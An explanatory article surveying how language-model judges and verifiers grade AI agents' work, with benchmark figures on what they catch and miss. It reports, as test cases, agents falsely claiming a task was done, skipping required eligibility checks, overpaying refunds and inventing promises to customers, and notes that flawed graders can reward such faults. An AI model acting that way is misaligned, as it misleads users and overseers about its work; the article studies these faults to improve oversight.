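# What LLM-based evaluators check in AI agent outputs and what they miss

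## What can an evaluator check in an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a request. It may search files, run code, query a database or send messages, and it reads each result before choosing the next step. It reports back when it stops. Agents now build spreadsheets, write software and change business records this way. Expert review is slow, so developers often have a second language model, or a program that a language model wrote, decide whether the work is acceptable. An *evaluator* is any language model, agent or model-written program that makes this decision.

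*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use an evaluator's grades to compare agents on benchmarks and to train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high grade. An evaluator that approves a certain mistake can therefore reward it repeatedly. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this risk for agents that build their own training data.

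### What a run leaves behind

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to email a CSV file (a table in plain text) of the company's refunds by region for the third quarter of 2026, with a two-sentence summary. When the run ends, an evaluator can examine up to four things. The *final reply* is the agent's closing message, which says that the table is finished and has been sent. The *deliverable* is the CSV file with its summary. The *environment state* is whatever the agent's actions changed in the systems it used, in this case a new message in the manager's inbox. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, including the database query that produced the figures.

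An agent's reply is weak evidence because the agent writes it. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome that counts is whether the database contains a reservation. A trajectory is better evidence but can still be insufficient. A logged call to the mail tool shows that the agent tried to send an email, but confirming delivery may require the mail server's own record. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects evidence on each run through three separate channels: traces of the agent's actions, audit logs from the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards.

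### Judges, agentic judges and executable verifiers

A *judge* is a language model that reads material about the work and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the supplied context (the request, perhaps with a list of criteria or a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge receives nothing besides x and C. If its prompt contains only the request and the CSV, it can read a few regions, some plausible sums and a fluent summary, but it can't check them against the database. If the prompt also contains the trajectory, the judge can find the date filter in the query, though it has to pick it out from the other steps.

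An *agentic judge* can open files, run code or query the environment before it returns a verdict. In the refund case, it could run its own query for July to September and compare the totals.

An *executable verifier* is a program that returns pass or fail without any model's judgment at grading time, though a model may have written the program. It can check only what it receives as input. In Yin and colleagues' benchmark, verifiers for tool-use tasks receive the text of the agent's calls, with function names and arguments. Verifiers for tasks that change a system's state mostly receive the record of the interaction. Verifiers for programming tasks receive the proposed code change and a copy of the repository, where they can run tests.

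Even evaluators that all run on language models differ in what they can access. Dücker and colleagues compare four of them on investment-banking work. AutoRubric reads the whole trajectory but doesn't open the files. Archipelago gives its judge only the text extracted from changed documents, so the judge may not see the formula behind a spreadsheet cell. Agent-as-a-Judge finds and reads files by following a fixed workflow. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, works inside the agent's environment with a terminal and chooses its steps as it goes. Because a judge with a terminal could alter the files it is grading, Gandalf runs under a separate user account on a temporary copy.

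Many evaluations combine these tools. In Anthropic's example of a grader for a customer-service agent, programs check that a refund went through and was no more than $100, and a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy.

### Structural, behavioural and semantic checks

Suppose the agent mistakenly filters the database on April to June, the second quarter, and labels the result Q3. The file shows North with the highest refunds, at $41,200, and South with $36,500, and the agent names North in its summary as the region to investigate. The true figures for July to September were $38,900 for North and $52,300 for South, so the manager will investigate the wrong region.

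A *structural check* concerns form or presence. It can check that a file with the right name exists, that it opens as a CSV, that it has columns for region, quarter and refund total, that it has one row per region, and that the totals are numbers. The faulty file passes all of these checks. Even the quarter column passes, because the agent typed "Q3" into it.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested how often models fill correctly structured records with wrong values. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields a record must contain and the type of each, and then compared every value with a verified answer. In scores that give complex schemas more weight, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete records were correct. A schema validator would not catch errors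 like the one in the paper's example of a record that lists an "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist". Some of the gap between the schema and value scores comes from strict scoring, which treats "United States" as an error if the answer key has "American".

A *behavioural check* runs the work on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expects. If the agent also left the script that made the table, an evaluator could run it on a dozen invented refunds to check whether the sums are right and whether the script crashes when a region has no refunds. Whether this exposes the wrong quarter depends on the invented data. If the agent wrote the test itself and, under the same misreading, dated every sample refund in May, the script would pass. It would fail if the sample included a single July refund and the test required it to appear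 in the total.

A *semantic check* tests whether the content is right and serves the request, so the evaluator must understand both. In this example, the evaluator must work out which months the manager meant, compare the totals with the refunds for those months, and check the summary against the result.

| Fault in the refund task | Structural check | Behavioural check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|---|
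| The file has no region column | Catches it | Catches it if the test reads the output | Catches it |
| The script crashes on a region with no refunds | Misses it | Catches it if the inputs include such a region | Usually misses it |
| The file holds second-quarter totals under a Q3 label | Misses it | Catches it only if the inputs cover both quarters | Catches it, given access to the dates |
| The summary names the wrong region | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
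| The email never arrived | Catches it if the check covers the inbox | Misses it | Misses it if the evaluator sees only the file |

Programs can check meaning as well as structure and behaviour, and an LLM may check only structure. A one-line program that requires South's total to equal $52,300 checks meaning, and the faulty file fails it. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, experts set the properties and tolerances that define success, and a program reopens the delivered model or drawing to compare, for instance, its volume and surface area with those values. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents in conversation with simulated users, is designed so that each task has only one correct final database state, and a plain comparison of databases replaces human judgment. An agentic judge can open the refund file, confirm that the columns are there and approve it,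 but that checks only structure and costs more than running a program.

The one-line program's check depends on the number in it, which someone had to get from the right months. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires reviewers to recompute the expected answer from the specification and warns them of two traps. One is the *proxy*, a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass, such as a test that refunds are greater than zero. The other is the *shared mistake*, where the evaluator repeats the agent's error. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) explicitly prohibits several proxies in its test-writing guidelines, including tests that only look for a keyword or confirm that a file exists.

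A direct way to find out whether a check is a proxy is to run it on work known to be bad. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in a simulated organisation, tests its checks on about seven deliberately wrong runs per task, and 92.8% of the checks reject at least one of them. The equivalent here would be to keep the April-to-June file and confirm that the check rejects it.

Expected values can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected value was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, so the narrow expected value accounts for only some of the increase.

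Some requirements have no expected value to check against. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) separates criteria that a fixed procedure can settle, such as whether logs are kept for twenty-four months, from criteria that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. One rule can contain both. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, an evaluator can check the deadline by comparing two dates but needs judgment to decide which conflicts are material. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Adding up ten thousand refunds is tedious but fully decidable, whereas recognizing that a summary is useless to the manager takes judgment, even if any reader can do it at a glance.

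### Recall, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

An evaluator can approve faulty work or flag sound work, and one accuracy figure hides which of these it does. Take 100 criteria, of which experts find 90 met and 10 unmet, and treat "unmet" as the thing to detect. Four measures then describe an evaluator:

- *Recall* is the share of the real defects that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real defects.
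- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags.
- *F1* combines recall and precision: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Invented judge | Flags | Real defects flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate | 12 | 7 | 92% | 70% | 58% | 5.6% | 0.64 |
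| Strict | 20 | 8 | 86% | 80% | 40% | 13.3% | 0.53 |

The judge that approves everything is 90% accurate without examining anything. The moderate judge finds seven of the ten defects and is two points more accurate. The strict judge finds eight but is less accurate than the judge that approves everything. Dücker and colleagues report F1 because of this problem with accuracy. Of the 2,464 human-judged criteria they assembled, 66.3% are met, so approving everything gives 66.3% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

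A weakness of F1 is that it varies with the share of defects in a dataset. A verifier that marks everything unmet scores 0.504 on those banking criteria and 0.747 on a second dataset from the same authors, where 59.6% of criteria are unmet, so F1 values from different datasets are not comparable. Yin and colleagues use a measure that gives a verifier zero if it always returns the same verdict. They add the percentage of valid work that the verifier accepts to the percentage of invalid work that it rejects, then subtract 100. This equals recall minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points. The strict judge scores higher than the moderate one on this measure (66.7 against 64.4), but lower on F1. Neither ranking is right for every use, because some false alarms only take up two minutes of a colleague's time, while others discard good training data, which may be more harmful.

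An evaluator can also allow a third verdict besides yes and no. In *CoworkerBench*, the judge may rule a check undecidable from the evidence it has, and a run with such a check gets no score. A judge that has the refund file but no dates should rule the check on the quarter undecidable.

### From judges of text to Agent-as-a-Judge

Language-model judges were first used to evaluate text. In MT-Bench, a model compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one (You et al.). G-Eval and Prometheus added explicit criteria to the prompt. This works reasonably well for a chatbot, whose output is the text being judged, but an agent's output is often in files and databases that aren't in the judge's prompt.

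Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, gave the judge tools to inspect the files an agent produces. They wrote DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. One task is to write a program that recognises emotion in speech, and one of its requirements is that the accuracy be saved in a particular text file. Three open-source coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts spent a total of 86.5 hours judging each requirement and then debating until they reached a consensus. The agentic judge needed about two hours and $31 in model fees.

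For every coding agent, it agreed with the consensus more often than a plain judge did. The table gives the figures for judges that were not shown the trajectory. The last column, calculated from the consensus, is the score a judge would get by marking every requirement unmet.

| Coding agent | Plain judge | Agentic judge | Always "unmet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 55.2% |
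| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 57.1% |

When the judges were also given the trajectory, the plain judge agreed with the experts on 69% to 72% of requirements and the agentic judge on 87% to 92%. Zhuge and colleagues warn that agreement can mislead when most requirements are unmet, as they were here. The plain judge's 84.2% on MetaGPT is only about 6 points above the 77.9% it would get by marking every requirement unmet. The OpenHands result is more convincing, because the plain judge barely beats that strategy there while the agentic judge beats it by 33 points.

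The human experts also relied partly on structural checks. One read the code without running anything. The other two accepted a saved model if the file was in place and not empty. A judge can therefore agree closely with the experts' consensus and still pass a model that learned nothing.

Zhuge and colleagues also tested the judge on OpenHands' work, adding its abilities one at a time. The model alone reached 65.0% agreement. Agreement rose to 76.0% when the judge had a map of the project's files, to 82.2% when it could also read them, and to 90.4% when it could also locate the files relevant to each requirement. Letting it search the trajectory as well did not increase agreement. Access to the right file therefore accounted for most of the gain in 2024, though newer comparisons on office documents find a much smaller gap between the best judges with and without file access.

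## Which requirements do judges get wrong in a finished deliverable?

A spreadsheet or slide deck has to meet many requirements, and a judge may assess some reliably and others poorly. Dücker and colleagues measured this with BankerVerifierBench, a dataset of human verdicts on investment-banking work. Its tasks come from an earlier benchmark, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 requests of the kind junior bankers receive, such as building a valuation model in Excel or preparing slides for a client. Bankers wrote a rubric for each request, a list of criteria that the finished files either meet or fail.

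Dücker and colleagues picked 24 of these tasks at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted twelve and GLM-5 the other twelve, so the dataset contains only faults that these two older models made in one run per task. The 24 rubrics contain 2,464 criteria. Two practising bankers opened the original files and independently marked each criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. In the final labels, 831 criteria are unmet, and these are the defects an evaluator should find.

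The four evaluators introduced earlier then graded the same work, all using Gemini 3 Flash. AutoRubric reads only the trajectory. Archipelago compares the files from before and after the run and reads text extracted from the changed ones. Agent-as-a-Judge reads files in a fixed workflow, and Gandalf works freely in the agent's environment.

Gandalf disagreed with the bankers' final labels on 9.2% of criteria, Archipelago on 10.3%, AutoRubric on 11.1% and Agent-as-a-Judge on 18.5%. An evaluator that never opens a file came within two percentage points of one that can open everything. One reason is that agents often build spreadsheets by writing scripts, and the trajectory records the values and sections those scripts create. Agent-as-a-Judge does open files, but it disagreed with the bankers most often and flagged only 64% of the defects, compared with 86% for Gandalf. Dücker and colleagues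 suggest this is because its file reader takes considerable effort to get at formulas and layout.

Reading the trajectory was also the most expensive approach. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every criterion, and one pass over the 24 tasks cost $80.92 in model fees, compared with $9.81 for Gandalf and $14.36 for the agents to do the tasks.

File access alone can't explain the gaps between the four systems in these comparisons, because the systems also differ in their prompts and in how they divide up the work. Dücker and colleagues developed one of the four, Gandalf, and on the banking tasks they gave it a guide to banking conventions that the other three didn't receive.

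### Error rates by kind of requirement

Dücker and colleagues had a language model sort the criteria into nine kinds by what an evaluator must do to check them. The table gives the percentage of criteria on which each evaluator disagreed with the final human label.

| Requirement | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value matches the brief or source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
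| Required sections, files and columns exist | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| A calculated figure is right | 522 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| Dates and periods are in order | 123 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Labels match the specification | 223 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Disclosures and narrative are sound | 129 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| Accounting conventions hold | 113 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
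| Values agree across sheets or files | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 28.8 |
| Visual presentation is right | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 |

The error rate combines missed defects and false alarms, so a requirement that agents nearly always meet can look easy to judge even if judges miss the few defects. Error rates are also less precise in rows with fewer criteria. In the accounting row, one criterion changes the rate by about one percentage point.

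Judges do not consistently do better on form than on meaning. They rarely get wrong whether a section exists, but they make the most errors on fonts, colours and alignment, which are also matters of form. Narrative criteria, where the judge has to decide whether a qualitative claim fits the analysis, fall in the middle. Gandalf makes fewer errors on calculated figures (7.0%) than on whether a label has the right wording (9.0%).

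The result for calculated figures is less impressive than it looks, because many criteria state the answer. One requires a figure "within ±5% of $102.1bn". Another, which Lau and colleagues quote, lists the expected earnings per share for each of three years, with a tolerance of five cents. In these cases a banker chose the method and derived the figure when writing the rubric, so the judge only has to find the figure in the deliverable and compare the two. A judge that had to derive the figure itself, including choosing the method, could do considerably worse.

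Judges can find errors of meaning if they have the right material. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade agents' financial workbooks using a rubric, a reference solution and a structured representation of each agent's workbook. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 92% of 408 annotations. In one workbook, the agent had added up the wrong four quarters to get a twelve-month earnings figure, but the quarters were so similar that the final answer was still right. The judge found the faulty range, which a program that only compared the answer with the expected value would have missed. In another, the agent had pasted in correct results that it had computed elsewhere, and the judge objected that the cells held no formulas. Yen and colleagues picked these cases as notable successes, so the cases don't show how often the judge catches such errors.

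Handing a step to a model also did not appear to make verdicts less reliable in KNOWS, a benchmark in which agents research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its evaluators, described in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), use programs for some steps and a model for others. For example, a program can read a title's colour from the document's data, while a model decides whether an image suits the theme. An expert agreed with 82% of 100 verdicts drawn from the evaluators as a whole, and with 89% of a separate 100 that all came from model-judged steps. With samples this small, the difference could be chance.

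### Why is visual presentation hard to judge?

AutoRubric has no access to the finished slides, but it made only about four more errors than Gandalf on 406 presentation criteria, so opening the files helped very little. A slide's appearance depends on how software renders it, and neither the code that made the slide nor the text extracted from it shows the result directly.

Giving the judge a picture helps, but it can still miss layout defects. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, showed screenshots of 15 dense academic figures to a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text), and it rated 14 of them "perfect". A program that reads the position of every element from the layout software found only three figures free of defects. Li and Shi give two reasons for the gap. Content that runs past the edge of the frame doesn't appear in the screenshot, and some overlaps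 are too small for the model to make out. Part of the gap may also come from the program's strictness, because it counts any overlap of text by six pixels or more, and some readers would not notice an overlap that small.

Judges may also do better when asked about specific faults. In *ReDeck* (2026), a system for turning documents into slides, a vision-language judge checks for four: clipped text, overlapping elements, elements that extend past the slide's edge, and clipped images. Its verdicts agreed with layout measurements on 92% of slides. That is far better than the result in Li and Shi's test, but the narrower question can't account for the whole difference, because slides are often simpler than dense figures and the two tests define a defect differently.

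Judges can also be given formatting as data. Yen and colleagues planted single errors in correct workbooks, including wrong fonts, missing borders and inconsistent number formats. The judge caught 19 of 21 formatting errors, missing only two faulty colour schemes. It also caught 20 of 22 formula errors and all 11 accuracy errors. These results are much better than the banking judges' results on presentation, but this judge had a correct workbook to compare with. The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included only workbooks with planted errors.

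False alarms are the main problem for recent models that judge from pictures. *ScreenProof* (2026) tested such models on 600 real Android screenshots, half of which had display faults such as missing images or overlapping text.

| Judge | Faulty screens flagged | Normal screens flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 64% |

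All four judges find nearly every fault, but three of them also flag more than half of the normal screens. A developer who used one of these three to approve an agent's app would have to recheck most of the sound screens by hand. The judges in Li and Shi's figures made the opposite error, though on banking slides rather than app screens. Judges therefore have at least two separate problems with visuals. They can miss a defect that the image omits or blurs, and they can report defects in an image that has none.

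An earlier test of Gandalf suggests that presentation is not always among the worst categories. Lau and colleagues ran it on 13 banking tasks with 1,356 criteria, which bankers had sorted into six categories. Gandalf agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of criteria about presentation and readiness for the client, slightly above its overall 88.2%. That category is broader than visual style, so the two results are compatible, but they show how much the ranking depends on how the criteria are sorted. People also find it hard to agree on appearance. When bankers compared deliverables by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 side by side, their preferences on formatting matched the rubric scores only 51.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% for accuracy. Lau and colleagues partly expected this because their rubrics give presentation little weight.

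### Values that must agree across files

On criteria that require values to agree across sheets or files, Gandalf was wrong 15.4% of the time, even though it had all the files and could search them with code. AutoRubric, which had no files, was wrong 14.1% of the time, or on about three fewer of the 227 criteria. So missing evidence can't explain these errors.

The hard part is probably combining evidence from different files. Suppose the refund agent had also made a slide with a bar for each region. To check that the slide agrees with the CSV, a judge has to find South's total in both, notice that the slide gives it in thousands of dollars, and decide whether "52" is an acceptable rounding of $52,300. It also has to confirm that both figures cover the same quarter. None of these steps is hard for a current model, but the judge has to identify each step, and it will miss any mismatch between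 files it doesn't compare.

Lau and colleagues' earlier test had a similar result. Gandalf wrongly accepted 22.7% of the unmet criteria on internal consistency, compared with 13.2% of those on technical correctness. These misses matter because agents often make this kind of mistake, and Lau and colleagues list inconsistencies between files among the main obstacles for agents in banking.

Gandalf did worst on instruction following in that test, accepting 39.6% of the unmet criteria. These errors don't fit neatly under either missing evidence or evidence spread over several files. The category can include anything the banker asked for, from a file format to a choice of method, so its error rate is little help in identifying which kind of check failed.

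### When the evidence is in the environment

Dücker and colleagues also ran the same four evaluators on OpenClaw, a set of 24 personal-assistant tasks in which agents manage calendars, send messages and make bookings. Banking tasks end in files, but success in these tasks depends largely on the state of the environment, such as whether an event now exists in the calendar. Human judges had marked 396 criteria. The recall and false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

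| Evaluator | Error rate | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5.3% | 94% | 4% |
| AutoRubric | 7.6% | 90% | 4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 19.8% | 79% | 19% |
| Archipelago | 21.8% | 97% | 50% |

Archipelago had been nearly level with Gandalf on banking files, but here it made four times as many errors. It rejected half of the criteria that the agent had met, and these false alarms made up almost all of its errors. Comparing files before and after the run can easily miss a sent message, and a judge that finds no trace of the message will tend to conclude that the agent never sent it. Archipelago's high recall is misleading, because an evaluator that marks most criteria unmet will catch most defects. Allowing the judge to answer "undecidable", as CoworkerBench does, would at least separate missing work from missing evidence.

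AutoRubric did well because an assistant's trajectory records each message and booking along with the tool's response. It was also cheaper than Gandalf here, at $1.43 per pass against $7.68. Gandalf could query the applications themselves, and it made half as many errors as AutoRubric (10.0% against 20.0%) on criteria that require values in different places to agree, though there were only 20 such criteria. Dücker and colleagues have kept the OpenClaw dataset private, so other researchers can't check these figures.

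*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop applications, provides independent evidence that visibility affects a judge's accuracy. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, reads screenshots and the history of the agent's actions. On 518 checkpoints, its agreement with two human annotators was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The remaining errors occurred mainly because the screenshots didn't show the relevant state. The judge sometimes accepted an action that seemed from the history to have worked, when another window covered the true result. It also sometimes marked a checkpoint as failed because the agent had reached the required state and then minimised the window.

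If agentic judges are useful because they can access evidence, their advantage should shrink when everything relevant is already in the prompt. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on benchmarks that ask for the better of two written answers. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary model chose correctly 67.7% of the time and the best agentic judge 66.7%, while the other four agentic judges scored between 45% and 52%. On a second benchmark, one agentic judge was clearly ahead and the rest fell below the ordinary models. Most of the judges ran on small models of seven or eight billion parameters, and many of the ordinary models' strengths came from training for this task. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to expect tools to improve a verdict when there is nothing further to look up.

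### Extra tools, guidance and the choice of model

Giving a judge more help doesn't always improve its verdicts, even when there are files to inspect. Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf on the banking tasks with and without tools for looking up market data and company filings, and with and without the written guide to banking conventions. Neither aid had a measurable effect on F1, which stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations.

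The guide did change the kind of errors Gandalf made. With it, Gandalf flagged more criteria as unmet, which raised recall by 2.4 percentage points, lowered precision by 3.0, and left F1 roughly unchanged. The lookup tools may have been redundant because the agents had already copied much of the market data and many of the filings into their workspace, and the criteria often stated the expected value. Gandalf kept its terminal and file access throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that access helps.

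RewardKit, a similar evaluator that another team built at about the same time, gave the same result. When Dücker and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-Mini, it reached an F1 of 0.885 with its default inputs and 0.884 after they added the original request, the trajectory, the lookup tools and a shortened version of the guide. Gandalf scored 0.883 with the same model. In both systems, a judge works inside the environment and picks its own steps. This shared design may account for most of their accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm that because it included no version without it.

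Changing the model made a larger difference. Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models with similar F1 could also make opposite errors:

| Model running Gandalf | F1 | Defects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 | 111 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 22 | 266 |

The difference in F1 between GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3 Flash is within the range of chance, but the differences in missed defects and false alarms are not. GPT-6.1-Sol missed only 22 of the 831 defects and rejected 16% of the criteria that the bankers considered met, while Gemini 3 Flash rejected 7%. Archipelago also became stricter with GPT-5.4, which added about 238 false alarms per pass, and its F1 fell from 0.852 to 0.765. Upgrading the judge can therefore lower an agent's score on a fixed rubric even if the agent's work is the same.

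## What do judges miss in the steps an agent took?

An agent can break a rule and still produce a deliverable that meets every criterion. Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund, and the shop requires its agent to confirm that the order is eligible before paying. The agent skips the check but refunds the right amount because this order happens to be eligible. The customer gets the same money and reply as in a correct run, so only the trajectory shows that the agent skipped the check. If it does so again, it may refund an order that isn't eligible.

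*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether judges notice such faults at a simulated support desk. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and tell the customer only what the records support. The refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would.

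A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault. For each one, it changed one step of a correct run and replayed the result, so every tool response still came from the simulation. This design needs no human labels, because the program records which step it changed.

Two judges then graded all 400 runs. Both used Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model, with the procedure and the list of fault types in the prompt. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's reply. The step judge received the whole trajectory and an instruction to check each step against the procedure.

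| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge flags | Step judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 96% |
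| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (correct runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

### Why recall can overstate detection

The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it could not have detected the first four types of fault, because for those it received exactly the same text as for the correct run. It flagged 74% of the refunds made without a check because it tends to flag refunds in general. It also flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an order that was expired, non-refundable or someone else's.

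*Paired discrimination* corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run that the program altered to make it. The score is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of correct originals that it flags. A judge that flags both equally often scores 0, even if it flags most of the faulty runs, and a judge that flags every faulty run and no originals scores +1.

Of the faulty runs, 251 can be paired with their originals among the 100 correct runs. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 of these pairs, flagged only the correct run in 2, and gave both runs the same verdict in the other 206. Its paired discrimination is therefore (43 − 2) ÷ 251, or +0.16. All 45 pairs with different verdicts involve the two types of fault that change the reply, so the score is zero on the 151 pairs with an unchanged reply.

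Subtracting the overall false alarm rate from recall, without pairing, would give +0.28. That figure is too high because the faults are concentrated in refund cases, which this judge often flags even when nothing is wrong.

A rerun confirmed that the recall on hidden faults meant little. When Mohammadi used the same model and essentially the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four hidden fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

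The false alarms would also waste reviewers' time in practice, because most real runs are presumably sound. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, with the same mix of faults as in the test, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of them, along with 33% of the 950 sound runs, or about 314. Only 31 of its 345 flags would be right, a precision of about 9%, so a reviewer would open about eleven flagged runs to find one faulty run.

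### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The step judge, a small model, flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But 100 correct runs are too few to rule out false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

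The step judge had two advantages, a fuller view and a different instruction. To separate their effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then ran all four combinations of view and instruction.

| Judge sees | Judge's instruction | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
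| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

Telling a judge to check the agent's steps doesn't help it find hidden faults if it can't see those steps. Most of the gain comes from showing it the steps, even when the instruction asks only about the reply. With the steps visible and that instruction, the judge flagged all 100 refunds that the agent made without a check or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 lookups with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. The judge seems to have reported faults that affected money without being told to, but to have needed an explicit instruction to report bad lookups.

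Neither instruction made the judge check the reply properly against the steps. In one run the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the records contained no subscription. The step judge went through all six steps, found nothing wrong with any of them and passed the run with 92% confidence. The program used four invented promises. The step judge caught one of them, a €10 voucher, in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases combined. Its prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the records support. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its reasoning and accepted it.

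Llama 3.1 8B, a still smaller model, failed differently. Given the same view and instruction as the step judge, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its recall was 99%, but its F1 of 0.85 was no better than flagging every run would give. In 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it named the step that the program had changed. It could often find the most suspicious step but not decide whether that step was wrong. Only one prompt was tested, so the fault could lie in the prompt as much as in the model.

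Planted faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based program found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent an answer that reads like a resolution. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program passed, compared with 4 for the step judge. So the step judge's large advantage did not carry over to this sample. The sample is small, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the program can't detect invented promises or wrong lookups.

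The planted faults may also have been better hidden than real ones. When the program changed a refund amount, it left the old amount in the reply. In all 20 of its refund replies, the real agent stated the amount it had paid, which a customer or a judge could at least compare with the shop's terms.

### Finding the right step for the right reason

Developers often want to know what went wrong, not just whether something did. The step judge detected 257 of the 300 planted faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of those 257. Some of these labels are defensible, since a lookup with an invented product code is also a call that doesn't help the customer. But a team that used the labels to send each type of fault to a different engineer would send more than a quarter of the detected faults to the wrong one.

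In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight judges reviewed runs by customer-support and data-science agents one step at a time and explained each error they flagged. Each judge was given only what had happened up to that step. Professional data scientists, who could see the whole run, then marked each flag as fully right, right about the step but poorly explained, or mistaken.

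| Judge | Flags | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

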